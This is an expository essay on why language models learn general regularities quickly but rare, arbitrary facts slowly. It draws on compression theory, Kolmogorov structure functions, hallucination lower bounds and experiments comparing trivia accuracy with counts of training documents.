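# Why language models learn general regularities readily but rare contingent facts slowly

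## Compressible rules, incompressible facts and how language models are trained

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text, and its training text contains two kinds of knowledge. Regularities, such as a grammar rule, a spelling convention or a law of physics, are patterns that hold across many examples and that a learner can infer from some of them. Contingent facts, such as a stranger's date of birth or the house number of a shop, could have been otherwise and follow from no general rule. Models learn regularities readily, but they learn rare contingent facts slowly and often not at all, even when the training text states them. Developers who want a model not to know something can remove the documents that contain it before training, but this works only if the model can't infer it from the remaining text. The theory behind this difference in learning is older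 than language models and comes mostly from the mathematics of data compression.

Suppose someone films a falling ball for one second and records every millisecond how far it has dropped, to the nearest millimetre. There are about 4,900 possible distances, so each of the thousand entries takes a little over 12 bits (a bit is one yes-or-no choice) and the whole list takes about 12,300. But the formula d = ½gt² gives every entry to within the error of measurement. If no reading is off by more than a millimetre, the list can be replaced by the formula and a note of whether each reading was high, low or exact, which takes 1.6 bits per entry, or roughly 1,600 in total. A second list holds the telephone numbers of a thousand people, each made of seven random digits. A random digit takes log₂ 10, or 3.32, bits, so each telephone number takes 23.25 and the list about 23,250. No formula or change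 of notation shortens it. Someone with only half of each list could work out the missing distances to within a millimetre, but could only guess the missing telephone numbers.

### Shortest programs

Kolmogorov complexity, the standard measure of how far a string can be compressed, is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that outputs the string and then halts. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) gives the example of ten thousand 1s in a row, which a one-line loop can print. The digits of π look patternless, but their complexity is also low because a short program can compute them. A string is incompressible when no program much shorter than the string can output it.

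The length of the shortest program for a string depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. Suppose the shortest Java program for some string is 5,000 bits long. A Lisp programmer can attach that program to a Java compiler written in Lisp. The result is a Lisp program for the same string, longer by the length of the compiler. The same method works in the other direction. So for any two general-purpose languages, |K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ C, where K₁(x) and K₂(x) are the lengths of the shortest programs for the string x in each language, and C depends on the languages but not on x. The constant is negligible for a long string but can outweigh everything else for a short one, and Grünwald and Vitányi warn that an exact figure for the complexity of one particular string means little.

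That warning applies to birth dates, which are very short strings. Calling a single birth date incompressible is shorthand for a claim either about a long table of birth dates or in the older information theory of Claude Shannon. Grünwald and Vitányi (2010) explain the difference in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*. Shannon's measure applies to a source of messages and depends on how probable each message is. A source that can send only two messages yields at most one bit per message, even if both are long novels. Kolmogorov's measure applies to an individual object. For data from a source whose probabilities a computer can calculate, Shannon's entropy is roughly the expected, or average, Kolmogorov complexity.

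Most strings are incompressible, which can be proved by counting. There are 2ⁿ binary strings of length n. A program is also a binary string, and each program outputs at most one string. There are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ = 2ⁿ⁻⁹ − 1 programs of n − 10 bits or fewer, so fewer than 1 in 512 strings of length n can be shortened by ten bits or more. For twenty bits, the fraction is below 1 in 524,000. The argument holds for any code that a receiver can decode without ambiguity, so a cleverer file format would not help. We can therefore be confident that the telephone list needs its 23,250 bits.

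Nobody could prove that that particular list is incompressible. A short program is proof that a string compresses, but proving that it doesn't would require ruling out every shorter program. No program computes Kolmogorov complexity for every input, and by a theorem of Chaitin's, any given formal system has a limit such that it cannot prove that the complexity of any specific string is above that limit. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) notes that on typical machines this limit is often no more than a few thousand bits. In practice, people run an ordinary compressor such as gzip and use the size of the result as an upper estimate.

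### Two-part codes

Most real data fall somewhere between a repeating loop and a record of coin tosses. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* gives the example of a sequence of 10,000 bits with about four 0s for every 1. No rule determines any individual bit, but the excess of 0s is a regularity, and a code that exploits it needs about 0.72 bits per symbol, or about 7,200 bits for the whole sequence.

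A two-part code suits such mixtures. It describes the data D as a model H plus whatever the model leaves unexplained, and its total length is

L(H) + L(D | H),

where L(H) is the number of bits that describe the model and L(D | H) the number that describe the data with the model's help. If the model assigns probabilities, the remainder has length −log₂ P(D | H), so the more probable the model makes the data, the fewer bits are left over. The minimum description length principle is the advice to choose the model with the smallest total. For the falling ball, a straight line is cheap to describe and leaves large errors. A polynomial of degree 999 passes through all thousand readings and leaves no errors, but somebody then has to write out a thousand coefficients, which saves nothing. The parabola does well on both counts. Grünwald treats English in the same way: since most sequences of words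 are not sentences, one can describe the grammar once and then describe the text more briefly with its help.

Nothing similar shortens the description of the telephone numbers. Putting them into the model only moves the 23,250 bits from L(D | H) to L(H).

The method's weakness is that L(H) can be large in one notation and small in another for the same hypothesis. Grünwald considers this a real problem for the crude version given here. Later versions avoid it by using codes that do not describe the model separately.

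According to Grünwald, Solomonoff held in a 1964 paper that the ultimate model of a body of data may be the shortest program that prints it. Wheeler (2019), in *Compressibility and the Algorithmic Theory of Laws*, traces a similar idea to the physicist Ernst Mach, who saw the law of falling bodies as an abridged description that saves the trouble of recording each fall. Wheeler says that many of the developers of algorithmic information theory, the field that Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin began, endorsed the idea. He defends a strong form of it, in which the laws of nature are the algorithms in the best compression of all empirical data.

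McAllister (2003), in *Algorithmic randomness in empirical data*, argues that real data sets do not compress, because friction, vibration, impurities and the observer's habits affect each measurement in ways that follow no pattern. One of his examples is Johann Balmer's 1884 formula for the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits, which agreed with the measurements available to Balmer to one part in 40,000 but did not reproduce them exactly. Twardy, Gardner and Dowe replied in 2005 with what amounts to a two-part code, which states the curve and then lists how far each point lies from it. Balmer's formula supplies about the first 15 bits of every wavelength, so only the digits after those need listing. McAllister (2005), in *Algorithmic Compression of Empirical Data*, answered, in Wheeler's account, that the list of deviations still has as many entries as the data, so an infinite data set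 would need an infinite message either way. That may be a problem for a theory about the whole universe, but it matters little for a finite body of text, where removing 15 bits from every entry is a real reduction. McAllister does seem right, though, that no law shortens the deviations themselves, so each has to be recorded individually, as birth dates and telephone numbers do.

### The training loss as a code length

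The training objective of a language model is a measure of compression. In pretraining, the main stage of training, the model processes a very large body of text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it uses the preceding tokens to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss at that position is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that follows. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit, 1/1,024 gives a loss of 10 bits, and near certainty gives a loss close to zero. The training algorithm then makes small changes to the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to lower the loss on that text. Each update on text that states a given fact, in any wording, is one exposure to that fact.

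This loss is a code length quite literally, by way of a technique called arithmetic coding. The sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible next tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities. She keeps the piece that belongs to the actual token, divides that piece in the same way for the token after it, and so on to the end of the text. The final interval is as wide as the product of all the probabilities, and to name a point inside an interval of width w takes about −log₂ w bits. A receiver with the same model can repeat the divisions and read the tokens off. The message therefore has a length of about

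Σ −log₂ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

bits, which is the training loss summed over the text. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) draws the conclusion that current training methods have maximum compression as their objective. A better predictor gives the actual tokens higher probabilities, ends with a wider interval and so needs a shorter message. If one model averages 3 bits of loss per token and another 2, a text of a million tokens takes up three million bits with the one and two million with the other. The relation also runs the other way. As *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) notes, any code that a receiver can split up without ambiguity corresponds to a set of probabilities, short codewords going with likely messages. A good compressor is already a good predictor.

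Regularities and facts both contribute to a model's loss on a single sentence. Suppose a biography begins "Anna Weber was born on 14 March 1951". A model trained on other biographies has almost no loss on "born" and "on", because such sentences regularly take this form. It can also predict that a day, a month and a year come next, but not which ones. If it spreads its probability evenly over the options, the loss is about 4.9 bits for the day, 3.6 for the month and 7.5 for the year (over a span of 180 years), or 16 bits for the whole date.

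*Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats the whole of training as the construction of a two-part code, in which the network is the model and the summed loss is the remainder. The Kolmogorov structure function describes the trade-off between the two by giving the shortest remainder attainable with a model of a given complexity. Unlike the textbook version, which counts both parts, the ordinary training loss counts only the remainder. The loss doesn't penalize the network for what it stores, although the number of parameters limits how much the network can store.

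Coding can also run alongside training. In a prequential code, sender and receiver start from the same untrained network. The sender encodes a piece of text with the current network, both parties train on that piece, and they repeat this with the next. The sender never has to transmit the network, because the receiver ends up with an identical copy. The message length is the sum of the network's losses on each piece, measured before it trains on that piece. Anna Weber's birthday takes 16 bits to encode the first time it appears, and the drop in bits at its next appearance measures what the network retained from a single exposure.

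### Short programs that look like noise

Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. A program counts as short even if it would take longer than the age of the universe to finish, so the measure is a poor guide to what an actual learner will find. Finzi and colleagues illustrate this with pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short secret key into a long stream of bits. The generator and the key together are a short program for the stream, so the stream has low complexity. Yet if such generators exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved, no method that runs in a feasible time can predict the next bit noticeably better than guessing.

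Their remedy is to put a clock on the two-part code. Among all programs P that can assign probabilities to the data X within a time limit T, take the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

that is, its own length plus the expected length of the data once it has done its work. The length of this best program is what they call the epiplexity of the data: the structure that a learner with this much computation can extract. The expected remainder is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random to such a learner. By these definitions a pseudorandom stream has almost no epiplexity and nearly the greatest possible time-bounded entropy.

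Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update together by a fixed rule. Each cell's next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules, so eight bits are enough to specify one. They trained language models on 100 million tokens per rule to predict, from a random row of 64 cells, the row 48 steps later. Under rule 15, the loss dropped quickly and levelled off because there was little to learn. Rule 54 produces complicated but partly understandable patterns, and the loss kept falling slowly with more computation as the models learned a good deal of structure. Under rule 30, the models made no progress, even though eight bits and the starting row determine every cell of the answer.

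The simpler of their two estimates measures structure as the area between the loss curve and its final level. A sustained fall in loss means that the model has learned a lot. The area is almost zero for random data, because the loss never falls, and for very simple data, because it falls at once. They concede that the estimate is heuristic, and it is typically several times higher than their stricter one, though the two rank data sets similarly.

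In a separate experiment with eight steps of rule 30 instead of 48, a model did reach the lowest possible loss when it predicted forwards from the starting row. The obstacle is presumably the amount of computation between the start and the outcome, rather than the rule itself. Allowing the model more computation, or letting it write out the intermediate rows, might change the 48-step result.

So a regularity with a short description is not necessarily learnable, and a learner with limited computation has to be shown some facts that are not arbitrary as well as those that are. The five-hundredth digit of π is mathematically necessary, but a language model that has to answer without working it out probably knows the digit only if it has seen it in its training data. Epiplexity does not separate rules from facts either. The best program will also store an arbitrary fact that recurs often enough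 in the data, and the bits used to store it count towards epiplexity.

### Having to see a fact, and having to see it often

A birth date somewhere in a span of 180 years is one of about 65,700 days, so identifying it takes about 16 bits. Until some text supplies those bits, a learner can only guess. Strictly, the relevant quantity is the conditional information, which is the number of bits still needed once everything else in the training text is known. A mention of the person's school year, for example, would lower it. Incompressibility therefore explains why a model has to see an arbitrary fact at all.

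Incompressibility does not explain why a model so often cannot recall a date after training once on a sentence that states it in full. The date takes up only 16 bits, while a network of a billion parameters, at 16 bits each, takes up 16 billion. The date is just as incompressible for a database, yet a database keeps it after one entry.

Coding theory gives repetition only a small role. For a training text that mentions a million people, a two-part code that leaves Anna Weber's birthday out of the model uses 16 bits to encode it at every mention. Storing it in the model takes those 16 bits once, plus about 20 more to mark which of the million people it belongs to. Storage is wasteful for a birthday mentioned once, but it saves space by the third mention, when it has taken 36 bits instead of 48. By this reckoning, an ideal compressor with spare capacity would store every birthday that its text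 mentions at least three times. If a network far below its capacity needs dozens or hundreds of exposures, the cause must be how networks train.

Models learn rare facts slowly partly because each training update is small. Suppose, for illustration, that one update doubles the probability the model gives to the right date. The loss falls from 16 bits to 15, a clear improvement under the training objective, but the model still gives the right date a probability of only about 1 in 33,000. At that rate, it would need about fifteen more exposures to come near certainty. Meanwhile, training on other text changes the same parameters and can undo part of what the model learned, which researchers call interference. A database has neither problem. The size of each effect in real models has to be measured by experiment and can't be derived from the mathematics of compression.

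Rarity and arbitrariness are also distinct, though they are easy to confuse because they mostly coincide in ordinary text. Nearly every English sentence follows the rules of word order, whereas most birthdays are long-tail facts, which appear in very few documents. But some arbitrary facts are common. France's capital and the meanings of almost all words are arbitrary, yet models learn them well because text repeats them so often. Rules can also be rare, such as those for forming plurals in a language with hardly any written literature, or for scoring a card game played in one village. Because such a rule is short, a good enough learner could infer it from a handful of examples, but a given language model may or may not.

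If models do well on grammar and badly on birthdays, the cause could be how often each appears in the text or how arbitrary it is. To find out, an experimenter has to vary how often a fact appears while keeping it equally arbitrary, or remove the examples of a rule and check whether the model infers it from the rest of the text.

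## The order in which a data compressor learns rules and facts

### Spending a limited number of bits

A network has a fixed number of parameters, so it may not have room for every rule and fact that an ideal compressor would store. For data X and a budget of B bits for the model, the Kolmogorov structure function gives the length of the shortest possible remainder:

h(B) = min { −log₂ P(X) : K(P) ≤ B }.

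Here P is a model that assigns probabilities, and K(P) is the length of its shortest description. Kolmogorov proposed the structure function at a conference in Tallinn in 1973, according to *On Kolmogorov Structure Functions* (Epstein, 2024).

The remainder can only shrink as the budget grows. But the model and the remainder together describe X, so their total length cannot fall below the Kolmogorov complexity of X, up to a constant. Once the total reaches that minimum, the model contains all the structure in the data, and any bits added to it only copy noise from the remainder.

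Pan and colleagues illustrate this with a string in three segments. The first alternates 0 and 1 many times, the second has a subtler pattern, such as a 1 in every prime-numbered position, and the third is random. A very small budget is enough to describe the alternation, so the remainder drops early. It then stays level until the budget is large enough for a program that finds primes, and drops again. After that, it falls by only one bit for each bit added to the model.

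Ordinary text has many more steps, and their order depends on how much each stored item saves per bit. Suppose that a rule of verb agreement takes 10,000 bits to state and saves one bit in each of a billion sentences. It then saves 100,000 bits per bit stored. A famous person's birthday takes 36 bits to store, calculated the same way as Anna Weber's, and saves 16 bits at each of 10,000 mentions, or about 4,400 bits per bit stored. Anna Weber's own birthday, with three mentions, saves 48 bits for 36, or 1.3 per bit. A compressor with a small budget therefore stores syntax, one with a larger budget also stores common facts, and only one with the largest budget stores rare facts. Rules get no priority for being rules, so one that rarely applies could well come after the famous birthday.

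Vereshchagin and Vitányi (2004), in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, proved that for any limit on model complexity, the model that leaves the shortest remaining description of the data is, in a precise sense, the best explanation of the data among the models considered. Grünwald and Vitányi note that this holds even if the process that produced the data is not among those models.

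The staircase depends on which models are allowed. Epstein shows that if any program may serve as a model, the structure function is flat for every string that shares little information with the halting problem (the problem of telling which programs ever stop). Those strings presumably include all real text. The function is flat because a very short model can consist of just the statement that X is the output of some program of k bits that stops within t steps, which leaves every rule and fact to the remainder. Epstein concludes that two-part codes need a restricted class of models. Fixing a network's design restricts the class in this way, so the staircase is still a reasonable picture of a language model, but it doesn't follow from the general theory.

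### A fixed grammar and an endless supply of facts

Pan and colleagues built a simplified model of how text is generated, called the Syntax-Knowledge model, to calculate how fast a learner improves. For each sentence, the model first draws a piece of knowledge, such as the fact that Alice's date of birth is January 1, 2000. This determines which family of sentence patterns applies, since a fact about an animal needs different wording from a fact about a person. The model then draws one wording from that family, such as "was born on" or "entered the world on", and combines it with the fact. The syntax part has a fixed number of parameters, while the knowledge part can keep growing as the model generates more text.

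The knowledge comes from a Pitman-Yor process, which statisticians usually explain as a restaurant. Each table is a fact and each customer is one mention of it. Customers arrive one at a time, and each either joins an occupied table or opens a new one. If n − 1 customers already sit at K tables, the next customer joins a table of N_k people with probability

(N_k − α) / (n − 1 + β)

and opens a new table with probability

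(β + αK) / (n − 1 + β).

The number α, between 0 and 1, controls how readily new tables open, and β matters mainly at the start.

For example, when α = 0.5 and β = 0, a hundred customers might sit at ten tables: 60 at the largest, 20, 10, 3 and 2 at the next four, and one at each of the other five. The next customer then has a 59.5% chance of joining the largest table, a 0.5% chance of joining each table with one customer, and a 5% chance of starting a new table.

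New facts therefore keep appearing, but less and less often. The number of tables grows roughly as the number of customers to the power α, so with α = 0.5, a hundred times as many mentions bring ten times as many facts. The frequencies approach a power law, in which the i-th most common fact has a frequency proportional to i^(−1/α). With α = 0.5, the tenth most common fact appears a hundredth as often as the most common one. Pan and colleagues chose this process because words behave similarly: longer texts keep introducing new words at a falling rate, and a few words account for much of any text.

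### How the loss falls with more text

Part of the loss on any text is unavoidable, because no predictor could know which wording comes next. The excess loss is whatever a learner loses beyond that. For the best possible learner, Pan and colleagues prove that the excess loss per sentence over N sentences is at most of the order of

C_knw / N^(1−α) + C_syn / N,

where C_knw and C_syn are constants for the knowledge part and the syntax part, and the formula leaves out logarithmic factors. As in the prequential code, the learner meets each sentence before it has trained on it.

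N examples determine a syntax parameter to within about 1/√N, so writing it down takes about ½ log₂ N bits, which is 10 bits for a million sentences and 13 for a hundred million. The description of the syntax hardly grows, while the number of sentences it is spread over grows a hundredfold. Each new fact, however, needs its own bits. The number of facts grows as N^α, so the bits per sentence spent on facts scale as N^α / N, which is the knowledge term.

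Suppose α is 0.5 and each term contributes 0.1 bits per sentence. With 100 times as much text, the syntax term falls by a factor of 100, to 0.001 bits, but the knowledge term falls only by a factor of 10, to 0.01 bits. The knowledge term would need 10,000 times the original text to reach 0.001 bits.

For a variant with only facts, posed as questions and answers, Pan and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same order as the upper bound. This shows that facts are slow to learn, which the upper bound alone could not, since the true excess loss might be far below it. The proof assumes little more than that a learner incurs some loss on a fact it has never seen. Most facts with a frequency well below 1/N will not have appeared in N mentions, and together they make up a share of future mentions of order N^(α−1).

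The knowledge term may fall even more slowly for real text. Pan and colleagues trained models on Fineweb-edu, a large collection of educational web pages, and compared the loss curves with those from artificial data. They infer that the frequencies of facts in Fineweb-edu follow a power law with an exponent between 1.35 and 1.5, which corresponds to an α of 0.67 to 0.74 in the formula. At these values, a hundredfold increase in text would reduce the knowledge term only by a factor of three to five. The estimate is indirect because they did not count the facts themselves.

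### When a network runs out of room

So far the learner has had unlimited memory. Pan and colleagues also calculate the best that a model could do with C bits of memory, even if it had access to every fact and its true frequency. They assume that the excess loss on a fact falls exponentially with the memory allocated to it. Suppose that each bit halves this loss. A fact that accounts for 1 in 1,000 mentions and already has five bits then contributes as much excess loss as a fact with no memory that accounts for 1 in 32,000. Giving the common fact a sixth bit reduces the total loss more than giving a first bit to any fact rarer than 1 in 32,000. The best allocation of limited memory therefore gives none to facts below a certain frequency.

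The number of facts above the cutoff grows in proportion to C. With α = 0.5, a model with twice the memory can store twice as many facts, and the cutoff frequency falls to a quarter. More training text would not help the model learn facts below the cutoff.

The researchers tested this on invented biographies of 400,000 people, some of whom appear far more often than others. Birthdays are equally arbitrary however often they appear, so this design separates frequency from arbitrariness. They trained networks of 3.4 million to 253 million parameters and divided the facts into four classes by frequency. In the smallest networks, the loss fell mainly for the most frequent class. Larger networks reached the rarer classes one after another, in the order the calculation predicts. The same order appeared during training. The loss first fell for all four classes together, which the researchers interpret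 as learning syntax, and then fell sooner for frequent facts than for rare ones.

A network with 7.2 million parameters consistently gave wrong answers about facts that occurred fewer than 508 times, however many passes it made over the text. Because extra passes did not help, the network probably lacked capacity rather than exposure. The figure of 508 comes from one very small network and one artificial text, so it is not a general estimate of how many exposures a fact needs. The theory predicts no such cutoff for a network with capacity to spare.

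When everyone appeared equally often, the loss instead stayed nearly flat as the networks grew, dropped sharply at a critical size and then levelled off again. The theory does not cover this case, but the researchers plausibly suggest that, because no person appeared more often than the others, a small network gained no advantage from learning about one before another.

The networks also learned some attributes earlier than others. A person's field of study was easier to learn than most, because it has fewer likely values. Even networks that had learned almost nothing else gave the correct city for a person's employer about 7% of the time, because New York accounted for 7% of the entries and they always gave the most common answer. A model can therefore score above zero on contingent facts when it has learned only a regularity about them.

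Pan and colleagues found a similar cutoff in the models they trained on Fineweb-edu. On PopQA, a question set with many obscure subjects, the smaller models failed on questions with less popular answers, while the larger ones got some of these right. Popularity is only a rough substitute for how often the training text states a fact.

### Facts that appear exactly once

Another line of theory starts from errors instead of code lengths. A language model hallucinates when it makes a plausible but false statement. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) derives a minimum hallucination rate from the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training text.

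The argument rests on an estimate that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a training text contains ten statements of birthdays: four of Einstein's, two of Marie Curie's, two of a local mayor's, and one each for two strangers. The Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next statement will concern someone new as the share of statements whose fact appears only once, which here is 2 in 10.

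To see why this works, take n + 1 independent statements and set one aside at random. It is new relative to the other n exactly when its fact appears once in the whole set. The probability that a fresh statement is new therefore equals the expected share of facts seen once. In symbols, a fact of probability p is absent from n statements and then turns up in the next with probability p(1 − p)ⁿ. Its expected contribution to the share of singletons among n + 1 statements is

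(n + 1) · p(1 − p)ⁿ / (n + 1),

which is the same number. With only ten statements the estimate is crude, but the error shrinks roughly as 1/√n. The restaurant gives a consistent answer too. Five of its hundred customers sat alone, and the chance of a new table was 5%.

The share is of statements, not people. In the example, two of the five people appear once, so they make up 40% of the people but account for only 20% of the statements.

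A model is calibrated if its probabilities match actual frequencies. For example, when a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains on 30% of those days. If 20% of new birthday statements concern people absent from the training text, a calibrated model must assign about 20% of its probability to such statements. The training text contains no evidence about which of these dates are right, and each person has 364 wrong dates for every right one (leaving out the year and 29 February). Nearly all of that 20% therefore goes to false statements.

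A model could avoid these errors by repeating only what it had read, but it would then give no probability to the new people who keep appearing, so its loss on new text would be very high. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show that the training loss favours calibration. If a model gives too much or too little total probability to the statements whose individual probabilities exceed some threshold, multiplying those probabilities by some common factor would lower the loss, so training has not yet reached a minimum.

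Kalai and Vempala's inequality is, with a probability of at least 99% over the choice of training text,

hallucination rate ≥ singleton share − miscalibration − 300 F/H − 7/√n,

where F is the number of true facts of the relevant kind and H is the number of plausible false ones. For a record of who ate what, where and when, F/H is tiny. For birthdays it is 1/364, which makes the third term 0.82, so the inequality guarantees nothing unless more than 82% of statements are singletons.

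The 2025 paper removes this difficulty and also allows for questions and for the answer "I don't know". It compares generating a statement with judging whether one is true. Any language model can act as a judge, if one counts a statement as true whenever the model gives it more than a set probability. Kalai and colleagues show that the rate of generated errors is at least about twice the rate of misjudgments. In their model of arbitrary facts, every question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others. After N training examples, again with a probability of at least 99%, they find

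error rate ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where sr is the singleton rate (the share of training examples whose question receives a substantive answer exactly once), E is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and δ measures miscalibration. With a singleton rate of 20%, a billion examples, 364 wrong dates and perfect calibration, the minimum is about 19%. They also construct a calibrated learner whose error rate is at most about 20% in this case, so the bound leaves little room for improvement.

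Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relation in controlled simulations. The hallucination rate rose from near zero, roughly in a straight line, as the share of facts seen once increased. They then deliberately miscalibrated a model by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the text, which halved the hallucination rate in some cases. This is consistent with the inequality, which subtracts miscalibration from the minimum hallucination rate.

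For the same reason, the result does not make hallucination inevitable in a finished product. Later training can teach a model to decline to answer, though it makes the model somewhat less calibrated. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce, fit this account. The model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

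Kalai and Vempala use the singleton rate to estimate how many facts a model never saw, not how many it read once and failed to remember. They show that their bound is nearly tight with a learner that memorizes every fact in its training text, including those it saw once, and makes errors only about facts it never saw. The result therefore concerns why a model has to see an arbitrary fact, and does not explain why one exposure is so often too few.

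The bound also doesn't predict errors on rules. A model can learn to judge whether 17 is less than 252,395 without having seen that comparison, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for errors in such comparisons. The bound doesn't explain invented references to books and articles either, which were a notorious problem when they wrote. Most publications appear in several places, so their singleton rate should be low. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one possible cause, which would fit the frequency cutoff that Pan and colleagues found in small networks.

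### Ideal learners and independent facts

Real facts often depend on one another, but both theories treat them as independent. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that a report of what a woman had for lunch at a certain restaurant also reveals that she has eaten there. If someone has the same lunch every day, a model might correctly predict their lunch on a day it never read about. When one fact reveals part of another, the second fact's conditional information is smaller than these theories assume, and a model may do better than they predict on facts missing from its training text.

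The learners are also idealized. Pan and colleagues' main bound on excess loss is for the best possible predictor, and their calculation for limited memory assumes access to the true facts. Their question-and-answer variant allows an imperfect learner, but its upper bound assumes that the learner's excess loss on a fact seen t times is at most a constant divided by t + 1. They take that rate from the statistics of maximum-likelihood estimates, where it holds for large samples. Kalai and colleagues' lower bound applies to any learning method, so it gives little information about a particular one.

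Neither theory includes the small updates of gradient training, the order of the documents, or interference from other text, so neither can predict how many exposures a network with spare capacity will need to learn a fact.

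## Trivia questions compared with counts of training documents

The theories above describe ideal learners, and the biographies used to test them were invented. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, were among the first to study how real models learn real facts from ordinary training text. They asked language models trivia questions and compared the models' accuracy with the number of training documents that could have supplied each answer.

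### Counting documents

Nobody can read hundreds of gigabytes of text to find every statement of a fact, so Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. For the question of which city the poet Dante was born in, these are the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The researchers called these documents relevant because they assumed that a text that names both will often say how they are connected.

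The researchers found the names with an entity linker, a program that matches names in a text to entries in a reference database, so that "Dante" and "Dante Alighieri" count as one person. The linker took about three weeks to process 2.1 terabytes of text, including the collections used to train two families of public models, BLOOM and GPT-Neo. The questions came from TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, and Natural Questions, a set of queries people had typed into Google.

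To check the method, the researchers picked 300 TriviaQA questions and read one document that the method had counted as relevant to each. Only 33% of these documents contained enough information to answer the question. Another 27% contained some relevant information, so the paper reports a precision of about 60%. If the 33% figure also holds for rare facts, only three or four of every ten documents counted for a fact state the answer, and the count overstates how often the answer appeared in training.

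Later work has made the counting more accurate. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) annotated the whole of English Wikipedia so that "the team" in an article about a quarterback links to the Buffalo Bills, and "Buffalo" links to either the team or the city, depending on context. When they retrieved passages about a given entity, more than 97% of the passages mentioned it. With a plain text search that included nicknames, the share fell as low as 27%. A passage that mentions the right entity may still not state the fact in question.

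### Accuracy and the number of relevant documents

Kandpal and colleagues asked closed-book questions, which a model has to answer from its parameters alone. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when around 10 training documents were relevant to the question, and more than 55% when around 10,000 were. On average, each tenfold increase in relevant documents raised accuracy by about ten percentage points. The GPT-Neo models showed the same trend, and so did both model families on Natural Questions.

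Among questions with fewer than five relevant documents, accuracy was unrelated to how often the training text mentioned the question's entity alone or the answer's entity alone. Many documents about Dante and many about Florence apparently don't help much unless some of them connect the two, as one would expect for a contingent fact.

Rare questions, those with few relevant documents, might also be harder. To test this, the researchers used Natural Questions that five people had answered with the necessary background text, and scored each person against the other four. Human accuracy was highest on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. GPT-Neo models followed roughly the same pattern when the prompt included the right Wikipedia paragraph. So rare questions are not harder to understand or answer from a text. Neither comparison tests whether their answers are harder to memorize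 for some reason other than rarity, so that could still be true.

Researchers have since found the same relation in other models with public training data. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability of correct recall for an OLMo model after about 1.7 trillion tokens of training. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a positive correlation for Pythia-12B and finds that accuracy also rises with the frequency of the particular name a question uses for its subject.

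Accuracy is sometimes high even for facts that appear rarely in the training data. According to *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025), OLMo-7B, given five examples in the prompt, named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, although star and constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average in the training data. There are only 88 constellations, and many star names, such as Alpha Centauri, contain the constellation's name. If the test included such names, the model may have answered partly by a rule.

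*NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) is the most direct replication. It used small models called nanochat and the 97 million educational web pages they were trained on. For each question, the researchers retrieved the 100 best-matching pages, kept those that contained the answer, and used another language model to check whether each page really answered the question. Models of about two billion parameters were more than twice as accurate on questions with more than 50 confirmed pages as on questions with one to five. Models of about 560 million parameters answered almost nothing correctly, regardless of the number of confirmed pages.

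Kandpal and colleagues discarded questions with no relevant documents, because a count of zero was probably a linker error. Gu and colleagues kept the questions for which they had found no supporting page. On Natural Questions, one of their 1.9-billion-parameter models answered 0.8% of these correctly, against 19.6% of the supported ones. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, the figures were 1.5% and 11.4%. This fits the claim that a model has to see an arbitrary fact to know it. However, the two groups of questions also differ in other ways. Some of the unsupported ones, such as who won last year's college basketball title, don't have a fixed answer.

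### Retraining without the documents

Kandpal and colleagues tested whether the documents cause the knowledge by removing them and training again. They first trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a 305-gigabyte collection of English web text. They then sorted TriviaQA questions into bands by number of relevant documents (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on) and drew 100 questions from each band. They deleted every document relevant to those questions, about 30% of C4, and trained a second model on the rest. They trained each model for one pass over its text.

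The second model did far worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The difference was small on questions that had very few, because the first model had not learned most of those answers either.

The experiment is good evidence that omitting common facts reduces what a model knows. It is much weaker evidence for rare facts, because accuracy on those is already low and omission can't reduce it much. A model of this size, trained once on C4, would probably have failed most questions about rare facts anyway. The result doesn't establish that omission would keep those facts from a larger model that learns them when they are present. The information argument suggests that it would, as long as nothing else in the text reveals them, but this experiment could not have confirmed that.

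Exact-match accuracy may also hide partial learning. As with Anna Weber's birthday, seeing a fact in training can make the right answer more probable even if the model still answers wrongly. The first model could therefore have learned something about many rare facts that the comparison doesn't show.

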